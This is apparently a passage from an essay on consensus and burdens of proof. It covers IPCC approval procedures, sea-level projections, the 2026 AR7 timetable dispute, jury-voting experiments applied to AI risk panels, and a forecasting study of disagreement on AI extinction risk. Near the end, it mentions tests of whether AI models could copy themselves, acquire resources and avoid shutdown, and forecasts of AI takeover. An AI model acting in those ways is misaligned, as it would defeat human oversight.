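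Political statements have since simplified the hedged count, much as the public paper on Iraq simplified the 2002 estimate. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory* reports an accusation by Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director of National Intelligence in 2025, against Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease official during the pandemic. If she were right, some of the five votes for a natural origin would deserve less weight. Readers can't judge that from the count, because it contains no arguments. INR's two paragraphs, by contrast, gave reasons that anyone with access to the evidence could check against the tubes.

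## How the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reaches consensus

Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and its members are countries. The IPCC does no research of its own, but has scientists review published work. It has produced a full assessment every five to eight years since 1990, each with three main volumes on the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. Governments send delegates to go through each summary line by line with the scientists who wrote it and approve the wording. When American intelligence agencies debate the wording of an estimate, the politicians who will use it do not take part. The AI reports modelled on the IPCC did not copy its line-by-line approval.

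### From outline to approved summary

The procedure, as the IPCC (2013) last amended it, runs as follows:

1. Governments agree on an outline, a schedule and a budget.
2. The elected officers of each working group, the body responsible for one volume, choose authors from lists of experts that governments and observer organisations supply. They have to aim for a range of scientific views.
3. The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to comment.
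4. The authors revise it, and governments and experts comment on the second draft for at least another eight weeks.
5. The authors finish the chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments comment on the summary once more in writing.
6. Governments meet to approve the summary and accept the chapters.

Governments approve a text by discussing and agreeing on every line, but to accept one they only have to find it comprehensive, objective and balanced. The approval meeting for the 2021 physical science summary lasted from 26 July to 6 August, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021).

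The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and governments are supposed to consult the senior authors to make sure that it is. After the summary is approved, the authors may adjust a chapter to match it if they list the changes in writing. Governments have no right to approve a sentence that the chapters contradict, though they have more freedom to leave out one that the chapters support.

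In the approval meeting, the burden of persuasion falls on whoever wants a sentence included. If delegates can't agree on it, they usually soften it or drop it. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, review comments and replies, so readers can see what reviewers objected to and how the authors answered.

### Where disagreement goes

The IPCC's rules treat disagreement among scientists differently from disagreement among governments. When scientists disagree, the report's text must "clearly identify disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and give the arguments for them. *Aspiring to consensus*, a conference talk by the IPCC's chair (Skea, 2025), also quotes a duty to record views that the authors can't reconcile with the consensus but that are "nonetheless scientifically or technically valid". The authors decide which views are valid, and an author whose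 view is rejected has no right to record it in a signed footnote.

The IPCC's rules require governments to use their "best endeavours" to reach consensus, but don't define consensus. If governments fail to agree on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Formally, one country therefore can't veto a summary. In practice, governments work hard to avoid recorded dissents, often by defining a word. In the sixth assessment, for example, they agreed to refer to "unabated" fossil fuels, with a footnote explaining that a power plant could count as abated if it captured 90% or more of its carbon dioxide.

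Skea gives four examples of dissent that got into the record:

| Country and year | Objection | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, 2007 | To a sentence saying that nuclear power could supply 18% of electricity in 2030 | None in the footnote |
| Tuvalu, 2007 | To a reference to the "low costs" of forest projects | Page 15 of the relevant chapter says that costs rise significantly once the value of other uses of the land is counted |
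| Saudi Arabia, 2018 | To mentions of countries' climate pledges | The pledges were outside the agreed scope |
| United States, 2018 | To any suggestion that it endorsed the findings | Governments had not agreed to the chapters line by line |

Tuvalu's note is the most useful because readers can check it against the chapter. Austria's shows only that a government disagreed. The American statement is like the general disclaimers in the AI reports, except that readers can see who made it.

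### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has two scales for certainty. Confidence, from very low to very high, reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. Likelihood is a probability. Allan, Arias and colleagues (2021), in *Climate Change 2021*, the summary of the physical science volume, define the main terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
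| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely". American intelligence analysts start using "likely" at 55%, so they would call an outcome with a 60% chance "likely", but the IPCC would not. Unlike those analysts, the IPCC's authors may state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. For example, Allan and colleagues write that rainfall over land has "likely" increased since 1950, and faster since the 1980s, with "medium confidence".

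Calibrated terms can also make sentences hard to understand. Skea's example of their over-enthusiastic use is a 2014 passage about emission paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C. A reader has to consult the scale to learn that this means a probability of at least 33%.

### How a gap in the 2007 figures read as good news

Both scales are of limited use when scientists can't put a probability on something, as happened with sea level in the IPCC's 2007 report. Seas rise because water expands as it warms and ice on land melts. They can also rise because ice sheets slide into the sea faster. Satellites had recently shown that some glaciers in Greenland and Antarctica were speeding up, but the computer models of the time couldn't reproduce this.

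The authors projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s. The 2001 report had gone up to 88 cm, so some newspapers announced that the IPCC had cut its worst case by a third. Stefan Rahmstorf, a German climate scientist who attended the approval meeting in his government's delegation, explained on the blog RealClimate (2007) why this was wrong. His figures allow a rough conversion of the old upper limit into the new terms:

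| Step | Upper limit of the 2001 projection |
|---|---|
| As published | 88 cm |
| Leave out the extra allowance for uncertainty about land ice | 70 cm |
| Stop at 2095 instead of 2100 | 65 cm |
| Use a 90% range instead of a 95% range | 62 cm |
| Upper limit in the 2007 report | 59 cm |

About 26 of the 29 centimetres came from changes in what the number covered. Scientists had become less sure about the ice since 2001, so they took the allowance out, which lowered the top of the range.

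The 2007 summary warned in its table heading that the projected range of sea level rise was given "excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". The text below the table said that the upper limits would increase by 10 to 20 cm if ice flow sped up in line with temperature, and that "larger values cannot be excluded". It also said that some processes were missing from the models and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

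But the projections had to include some number for ice flow. For the highest-emission scenario, the best estimates of sea-level rise were 28 cm from warmer water, 12 cm from glaciers and minus 3 cm from the balance of snowfall and melting on the ice sheets. Another 3 cm was added on the assumption that ice would keep flowing at its average rate for 1993–2003, for a total of 40 cm. A constant rate was therefore the default, and anyone who expected faster flow had to supply published evidence before the table could include it. Rahmstorf thought the assumption had no scientific basis, since the flow had already accelerated.

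Scientists, rather than governments, chose to leave faster ice flow out of the summary's totals, and the chapter behind the summary left it out too. The German delegation proposed removing ice flow from the range altogether, which would have lowered the figures slightly but made clear what they covered. Nobody supported the proposal, and one reason the authors gave was that they couldn't redo the sums quickly. The Germans also failed to get a sentence into the summary saying that the models underestimated past sea-level rise. The sea rose by 1.8 mm a year between 1961 and 2003, compared with 1.2 mm a year in the models.

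Rahmstorf estimated that the ice could add 20 cm or more to the 59 cm, and that a warming feedback left out of the sea-level figures could add about 15 cm. That makes 94 cm before any correction for the models' record, and he concluded that nobody could rule out a rise of more than a metre. He stressed that he was not predicting such a rise, but argued that people assessing risk needed a wider range than 18 to 59 cm.

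A planner who raises a sea wall needs a number, but the only prominent numbers left out the danger. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, think that some users may have planned on this partial information alone. Others coped better, including the United Kingdom, which took the warning seriously and developed its own high-end scenario for contingency planning in its 2009 assessment. Some people at the time defended the panel's refusal to give a likely range that the science couldn't support, and some of them thought it courageous.

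### What changed by 2021

The IPCC's next attempt, in 2013, had a different fault: regional assessments misread its "likely" range for sea level. The IPCC meant that the chance of a result outside the range was about one in three. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that relied on these figures without help from an IPCC author. Four treated the range as 90% certain, one read it as 66–100%, and none used the intended meaning. If results outside the range are equally likely to fall above or below it, a planner who read it as 90% certain thought there was a 5% chance of exceeding the top, when the IPCC meant about 17%.

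For its 2021 report, the IPCC estimated the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise in four ways and showed how far the results differed. Two methods used groups of ice-sheet models, a third used a single model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and a fourth used the judgments of ice experts. The IPCC had medium confidence in projections limited to the processes that the two groups of models covered, and low confidence in projections that included a wider set of processes.

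They then built each range to be consistent with every method behind it. Each method gives a low level, which the sea has a 17% chance of staying below, and a high level, which it has a 17% chance of exceeding. They took the lowest of the low levels as the bottom of the range and the highest of the high levels as the top. Whichever method is right, the sea has at most a 17% chance of being below the range and at most a 17% chance of being above it, so it has at least a 66% chance of being inside. Disagreement among the methods widens the range, so it can no longer lower the top.

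The 2021 figures below come from ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by a group that campaigns on ice and snow. The emission scenarios in the two reports are similar but not identical.

| | 2007 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest emissions | 0.18–0.38 m | 0.28–0.55 m |
| Intermediate emissions | 0.21–0.48 m | 0.44–0.76 m |
| Highest emissions | 0.26–0.59 m | 0.63–1.01 m |
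| Meaning of the range | Spread of model results, with no likelihood attached | At least 66% likely, for processes understood with medium confidence |
| Rapid ice loss | Perhaps 0.1–0.2 m more, larger values not excluded | Up to about 2 m in total not ruled out |
| End date | 2090–2099 | 2100 |

By 2021, the summary included figures for the last danger. As quoted by RealClimate, it states that a sea level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150 under very high emissions "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". The chapter calls this a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline", which could happen if ice shelves break up early, the ice behind them becomes unstable, and Greenland loses ice faster than projected.

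The label "low-likelihood" is awkward, because scientists who are deeply uncertain about a process can't easily know that its likelihood is low. The IPCC's glossary addresses this by defining the term to include outcomes whose probability is "not well known", but a hurried reader will see only "low-likelihood". The wording is still a large improvement on the 2007 wording, because this "cannot rule out" finding comes with a size, a date, an emissions scenario and a mechanism. Under the test in the hormone case, a government could rely on it as evidence of a specific hazard.

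Readers still have to decide whether to build for 2 m. California's 2018 guidance, for example, told planners with little to lose to use a sea level with a 17% chance of being too low, and those protecting something critical to use an extreme scenario based on a 2.5 m global rise. Both groups relied on the same science, as Jeffrey had recommended for the vaccine. After the 2021 report, a US government task force lowered its extreme scenario from 2.5 m to 2.0 m, so putting a number on the worst case doesn't always raise it.

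The IPCC produced low-confidence ranges only for a low and a very high emissions scenario, because too little had been published on the scenarios in between. This gap is important because, as Kopp and colleagues point out, current policies lead to emissions in the middle. The researchers are open about such limits, but they are not neutral judges of the new method, since several of them, including Kopp, helped draft the 2021 summary.

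### The argument over the null hypothesis

In 2011, three climate scientists debated in the journal *WIREs Climate Change* where the burden of proof should lie when researchers study whether people have influenced a flood, a drought or a trend. Researchers usually start from the null hypothesis that people have had no influence.

Trenberth (2011), in *Attribution of climate variations and trends to human influences and natural variability*, proposed reversing the burden of proof. The IPCC had already called warming unequivocal and judged it very likely that people had caused most of it. He argued that researchers should therefore assume a human influence on a change in climate, and that anyone who denied it should have to show that there was none.

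*In defense of the traditional null hypothesis* (Allen, 2011) argues for keeping the old starting point because it still leads to useful questions about particular events, such as whether human influence raised the risk at all and whether it more than doubled it. Doubling matters legally. If warming has more than doubled the risk of a certain kind of flood, more than half of such floods would not have happened without it, so a claimant could say that warming more likely than not caused a particular one.

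In *Nullifying the climate null hypothesis*, Curry (2011) rejected reversing the burden of proof for another reason. She thought a yes-or-no test was poorly suited to such a complicated question, whichever side had the burden, and wanted to drop the test. She also warned that if human influence became the null hypothesis, scientists would direct their efforts towards disproving it and funders would pay for that work. Allen thought her alternative was worse than Trenberth's.

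Trenberth's reversal would not have changed the IPCC's main conclusion, since the evidence for human-caused warming is strong enough to reject the traditional null hypothesis. It would have changed how researchers reported weaker evidence. Suppose a study estimates that warming added 10% to the rain from a storm, with a 95% interval from −5% to +25%. Researchers following the traditional rule would report that they found no significant human influence, while those following Trenberth's would report that they found nothing to contradict it. Allan and colleagues, for example, found "only limited evidence, with medium agreement" of human influence on the loss of ice from Antarctica. With the burden reversed, the ice loss would have counted as partly human-caused until someone showed that it wasn't.

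Trenberth's rule has a technical problem too. No data could disprove "people had some influence", because the influence might be too small to measure. A workable version would have to name an amount, such as "at least 5% more rain", and the data in the storm study couldn't rule that out either. It would also have to state a direction, since warming makes some events, such as cold spells, less likely.

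He was right, though, that researchers shouldn't approach each storm as if they knew nothing about the climate. They can use that knowledge without reversing the burden of proof. Suppose that physics and earlier studies make it 90% likely that warming has worsened a certain kind of storm. A study of one region has a 40% chance of detecting the effect if it is real and a 5% chance of a false positive if it isn't. If the study finds nothing significant, the probability becomes

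(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 85%.

Readers will get very different impressions of the same data if one scientist reports "no significant influence" and another reports "85% likely, down from 90%."

### Too cautious or too sure

Some researchers think that the IPCC's habits make it understate danger. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, compared past projections with what happened and found that scientists had been too conservative about several important effects of warming, including sea-level rise. They called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They attribute it to scientists valuing restraint and being wary of seeming emotional, which leads them to ask for more evidence for alarming results than for dull ones. If so, the standard of proof varies with the conclusion, and this can happen without anyone deciding on it or noticing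 it.

The pattern in the record is suggestive, but Brysse and colleagues chose which projections to examine, the periods for comparison were short, and projections of global temperature had done reasonably well. It is also hard to tell a scientist's reluctance to sound dramatic from an ordinary gap in a model.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that the search for agreement itself draws attention to the expected outcome, and that the numbers attached to it then stick in policymakers' minds. Extreme possibilities drop out because experts disagree about them. They wanted the IPCC to report what consensus leaves out, and the 2021 sea-level range largely does this. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote all three critical papers on sea level cited here (2007, 2013 and 2023), so they are not three independent opinions.

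The InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, reviewed the IPCC's work in 2010. Its report, *Climate Change Assessments*, concluded that the IPCC's 2007 volume on impacts had assigned high confidence to some statements for which there was little evidence. One was that yields from rain-fed farming in some African countries could fall by up to half by 2020. Other statements were too vague to be proved wrong, and high confidence in a vague statement is easy to justify. The same volume wrongly claimed that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. In a statement about that error, which Skea reproduces, the IPCC's leaders admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

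These findings are compatible. The physical scientists left out a danger they couldn't calculate, while some authors on impacts included dangers they hadn't checked. How an assessment treats thin evidence seems to depend on its writers' habits, and neither group based its practice on a stated burden of proof.

The early reports on Antarctica managed to be too cautious about the danger and too sure of themselves at once. Kopp and colleagues collected what the authors wrote about a collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, or a large rise in sea level from it, within about a century:

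- 1990: "unlikely"
- 1995: the likelihood is "low", although lack of knowledge "limits the ability to quantify the risk"
- 2001: "very unlikely"
- 2007: on how fast the ice would flow, "we cannot assess the likelihood"

In a single paragraph in 1995, the IPCC admitted that it didn't know enough to measure the risk and then called it low, which is an example of a proof-of-harm rule. The geologist John Mercer had warned in 1978 that there was no way of knowing whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic, and the IPCC took almost thirty years to return to his position.

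The InterAcademy Council's review led to reforms, which the IPCC completed in June 2012 (IPCC, 2012). They included a procedure for correcting errors and a policy on conflicts of interest. Better rules for checking sources should help reviewers catch another error like the Himalayan glacier claim, but are less likely to help them notice an omission, because there is no faulty source to find.

### The case for consensus

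The best argument for the IPCC's method is that countries with strong reason to want weaker wording have to agree to it, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and other sellers of oil and gas. In 1995 governments approved the statement that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2021 they had approved the statement that human influence on warming is "unequivocal". Claims that survive these countries' objections are hard to dismiss as activism, and governments would find it awkward to dispute in negotiations a sentence their own delegates accepted.

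Like Ressa's "minimum we all agree on", an approved sentence is good evidence that the problem is at least as bad as described, but poor evidence that it is no worse. The public debate over whether people are warming the planet needed a firm minimum. But the minimum is the wrong number to use when deciding how high to build a sea wall, because the sea could rise further.

The long review also helps, because authors must respond in writing to specialists they didn't choose. Without such a process, politicians could each pick the scientist they liked best, and the 2008 hormone ruling shows how easily a government can find a respectable one. The IPCC's method has worked best where governments could wait years and the evidence kept growing.

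### The deadlock over the seventh assessment

The IPCC also sets its timetable by consensus, and disagreement over it has nearly stopped the work. Keating (2026) reports in *Q&A*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, that governments agreed in January 2024 to publish the final synthesis of the seventh assessment in 2029, but have not agreed on when its three main volumes should appear. Countries disagree about whether all three should be ready for the next "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028.

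Small island states, the poorest countries and many developed ones want the IPCC's next reports finished in time for the global stocktake. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted, according to *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026). They argue that a slower schedule would protect scientific rigour and let more countries take part. The argument has some merit, because a government with few climate specialists can't review thousands of pages quickly. But some of the countries making it also have an interest in a stocktake without the latest findings on how to cut emissions.

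A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to fail. It did reduce the choice to four timetables, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
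| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Bomzan also notes that the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even on the two fastest schedules, only the physical science volume would be out by then, though all three volumes would be ready for the summit.

The Addis Ababa meeting also left the IPCC without a budget for 2027. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) describes this as a serious funding crisis. Governments met again online and agreed on a budget early on 4 December, but postponed talks on the timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) quotes Robert Vautard, co-chair of the physical science group, who called the IPCC's upbeat press release "misleading" because the work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

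Skea had said in April that the volumes could all appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the schedule before the end of 2026. If he was right, the postponement has already ruled out that date. Countries that wanted a later date didn't have to persuade anyone, because a later date was the default without an agreement. The IPCC's rules let governments decide procedural questions under the World Meteorological Organization's regulations, which allow votes. Governments could dispute whether a publication schedule is a procedural question, and so far they have kept seeking consensus.

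## Experiments on voting rules, assigned dissenters and disagreement about AI risk

Researchers cannot isolate the effect of the burden of proof from a single historical case, because too much else happened at the same time. On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers faced a reversed burden of proof, an impatient customer and incomplete flight data, and there is no way to separate the effects of the three. In an experiment, researchers can give many groups the same problem, vary the voting rule or the type of dissenter, and compare the results. Experiments are less realistic, though, because the subjects are mostly students who have no careers at stake.

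### When a unanimity rule backfires

In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can make innocent defendants more likely to be convicted, even though the rule seems to protect them. Under this rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the other jurors vote to convict. A juror who realizes this may decide that the evidence behind the others' votes outweighs the juror's own evidence of innocence, and so vote to convict.

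Suppose an AI risk panel can declare a system dangerous only if all six members agree. Each member has separate evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and the two errors are equally bad. One member has reassuring evidence, and the other five vote according to their own evidence. The reassured member's vote affects the outcome only if the other five all vote "dangerous". In that case, the six pieces of evidence together favour danger by (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, so the reassured member should vote "dangerous" too.

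If everyone reasoned like this, the votes would no longer carry any information, so the members settle on a mixture. Let s be the probability that a member with reassuring evidence votes "dangerous" anyway. Such a member is indifferent between the two votes when

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.3s)^5 = 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.7s)^5,

which gives s ≈ 0.65. About two-thirds of the time, members with reassuring evidence vote against it.

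Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory of strategic voting on groups of three and six people. Each person drew a ball from a hidden jar in which 70% of the balls matched the jar's colour, and the group voted on which jar it was. One colour stood for guilt. Under the unanimity rule, 36% of people with an "innocent" ball voted to convict in groups of three and 48% did in groups of six, compared with predictions of 31% and 65%. So people did vote strategically, but less often in groups of six than the theory predicted.

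That shortfall considerably affects the group's errors. The table applies each way of voting to the six-member panel. The third row assumes that the panel members vote at the average rates seen in the laboratory, where about 90% of people with a "guilty" ball voted to convict.

| How the six members vote | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity needed for "dangerous", everyone votes honestly | 0.07% | 88% |
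| The same rule, members vote as the theory predicts | 19% | 49% |
| The same rule, members vote as people did in the laboratory | 5% | 79% |
| Four votes needed for "dangerous", everyone votes honestly | 7% | 26% |

In theory, the unanimity rule produces more false alarms than the four-vote rule, although its purpose is to prevent them. As panels grow, the false alarm rate under unanimity rises towards 23%, while both error rates under majority voting fall towards zero. The experiment did not support this part of the theory. Groups that needed unanimity convicted fewer innocent defendants than groups that voted by majority, and the rule's real drawback was that those groups acquitted guilty defendants.

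For a panel that must be unanimous to declare a system *safe*, the two columns are swapped. Under the theory, such a panel would clear 19% of dangerous systems, because members with worrying evidence would defer to colleagues they assumed had seen something reassuring. At the laboratory rates, it would clear 5% of dangerous systems and stop 79% of safe ones. A government that wanted a strict proof-of-safety rule might accept that many false alarms in exchange for the low miss rate.

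All of this assumes that members vote without talking first, but members of real panels do talk. Peter Coughlan's reply, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), added two features of real trials to the model: a trial ends in a mistrial if the jury can't agree, and jurors can communicate before they vote. Under certain conditions, either addition makes it best for jurors to vote honestly, and unanimity then avoids errors better than any other rule. An AI panel's nearest equivalent to a mistrial is a decision to ask for more tests.

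Later experiments support Coughlan on communication. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv, 2011) found that voting rules led to clearly different outcomes when group members could not talk, and to much more similar ones when they could. Members mostly told each other the truth about their evidence. However, Feddersen told his business school's magazine (Chen, 2002) that the unanimity rule doesn't seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

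Panel members find it easiest to discuss evidence honestly when they want the same thing. A member who would stop a system at a 5% chance of danger has a reason to play down reassuring evidence in front of colleagues who would stop it only at 50%. If an AI panel has not agreed on a standard of proof, its members may be arguing about the standard when they appear to be arguing about the evidence. Agreeing on the standard before anyone presents results would remove at least this reason to play down evidence.

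### Sincere dissenters and appointed ones

A panel whose members all agree can appoint someone to argue the other side. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues Keith Brown and John Rogers doubted that this works as well as having somebody who really disagrees. Their paper *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups in which a member had been told to play devil's advocate. They tried three versions of the role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion. The sincere dissenter did better than all three versions, measured by the number and quality of solutions people thought of.

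*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, a related experiment by Nemeth and other colleagues from the same year, examined the thoughts people had after hearing each kind of critic. A devil's advocate tended to prompt further arguments for the view people already held. One plausible reason is that nobody has to wonder why an advocate believes what they are saying. A group that has heard its appointed critic may also feel that it has considered the alternatives when it has only rehearsed its answers to them.

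Charles Schwenk's 1990 review, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, is more favourable to assigned devil's advocates. He pooled experiments that compared devil's advocacy with receiving only an expert's recommendation, and found that the advocate improved decisions. The results were less consistent for dialectical inquiry, in which a critic proposes a complete rival plan.

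Schwenk's and Nemeth's findings can be reconciled because Schwenk compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth compared one with a real opponent. An appointed critic can be better than none but not as good as a real opponent. They also measured different things. Nemeth's groups produced more and better ideas, but a panel could produce many original ideas about a model and still misjudge it.

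This evidence favours choosing some members who already disagree over assigning the role of dissenter to someone who doesn't. It also favours protecting them, since a sincere dissenter, unlike an appointed one, can suffer for dissenting. The US intelligence reforms after Iraq rely on both assigned alternatives and real objections, and the evidence suggests that assigned alternatives are useful but less effective than real objections.

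### What published disagreement does to public support

The main argument against printing a minority view is that the public will take it as a reason to do nothing. Some evidence supports this. In a survey experiment reported in *Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen told Americans about differing amounts of disagreement among scientists. Even a modest amount reduced support for environmental policy.

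Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments of this kind in 2020 and found that news of disagreement among experts tends to lower people's trust or acceptance. Technical uncertainty, such as a range around an estimate, usually does no harm and sometimes helps. A panel that reports its disagreement as a range, say 3% to 70%, may therefore lose less trust than one that describes two camps, though readers might not treat a range that wide like an ordinary margin of error.

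People can misjudge expert consensus even when they see the exact vote count. In Derek Koehler's *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), some participants saw only how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, while others also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments perceived less agreement among the experts and were worse at telling issues with a strong consensus from issues without one.

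Koehler's result complicates the case for having panels publish signed dissents with reasons. The reasons make a dissent useful to specialists, as INR's two paragraphs on Iraq were, but they also lead ordinary readers to overestimate it. Panels could limit this effect by putting the count in the summary and the reasons in the body, although a similar arrangement buried INR's doubts about uranium on page 84.

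Lower support is also not always a mistake. If a panel really is divided about whether an AI system is dangerous, people who become less sure on hearing this have learned something true. The drop in support is a problem only when readers come away thinking that experts are more divided than they are. The environmental experiment also tested doubts about a danger, whereas a published note from a panel member who thought the main text too mild could well increase support for action.

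### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The most thorough attempt to find out why informed people disagree about AI risk followed a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events) estimated the risks to humanity and tried to persuade each other, but failed. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster with 0.38%.

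Some readers blamed a lack of effort, so the institute tried again with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, March 2024) reports on 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants who worked on the question for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Participants read, wrote forecasts, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

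They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

| | Sceptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
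| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Some severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Even this small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two sides could describe each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

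Different expectations about the near future mostly don't explain the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. The crux that would bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each side, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

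Even that small gain comes mainly from the case where testers don't find these abilities, because the concerned participants would then become slightly less worried. The median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if testers did find them, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. The two sides also trusted different people. If leading alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the concerned group would give that some weight, while the median sceptic wouldn't change their estimate.

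These figures call for some caution. The institute picked people because they disagreed, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on AI risk, paid for the project and suggested some of the concerned participants. No comparison group debated for less time or under other rules. Participants' forecasts of how an event would change their views were also unstable. After considering for ten minutes whether AI would kill growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the concerned participants treated this as one of the worst possible signs. After an hour on nearly the same question, the median participant treated it as a good sign, presumably because such warnings might provoke a response in time.

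### Which claim is the extraordinary one

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that has lasted for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group found it extraordinary to say that humanity would carry on as usual beside something more intelligent than itself, given that many large mammals died out on most continents after people arrived.

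One participant called the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". A sceptic lists what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies the probabilities. If there are five steps and each has a 50% chance, the probability of extinction is about 3%. A concerned forecaster instead lists what would have to go right for humanity to survive, and the same numbers give a 3% probability of survival. The answer depends entirely on which outcome needs a list of conditions. Each side treats the outcome it expects as the default and places the burden of proof on the other.

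In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) apply the many-steps method to AI's abilities. They ask when AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, break this into a series of necessary events, and multiply the probabilities. Small changes in these probabilities greatly affect the result. Ten steps at 60% each give 0.6%, ten at 80% give 11%, and ten at 90% give 35%. Each probability also has to assume that all the earlier steps have happened. If engineers have solved the hardest problems, the remaining ones are probably easier than they look now, and a forecaster who forgets this will multiply too many low numbers. The reverse list, of safety problems that must all be solved, has the same fault, because a society that has solved four difficult ones is more likely to solve the fifth.

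Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, had addressed the demand for extraordinary evidence two years earlier in *Forecasting transformative AI* (Karnofsky, 2021). He put the chance of transformative AI, which would automate nearly all the work of scientific and technological progress, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He thought it reasonable to find this too wild to believe without very good arguments, and said he had first reacted the same way. He then asked what that reaction was based on.

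His answer was that it usually rests on a starting probability taken from some simple comparison. "My startup will be the next Google" sounds wild because most startups come to little. Karnofsky uses "burden of proof" for the distance between such a starting point and the claim, which is closer to a standard of proof. The trouble is that there are several comparisons to choose from:

- Someone who hears that this may be the most important century in history can point out that there are a great many centuries. Karnofsky's own adjusted figure for a given century is about 1 in 1,000. To get from there to 15%, the low end of his estimate, the evidence would have to be about 176 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false.
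- Someone who knows only how long people have tried to build such an AI, how much they have invested and that they have not succeeded yet gets a much higher figure. An Open Philanthropy study that used this approach put the chance at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Evidence only eight times as likely if the claim were true would raise 20% to two-thirds.

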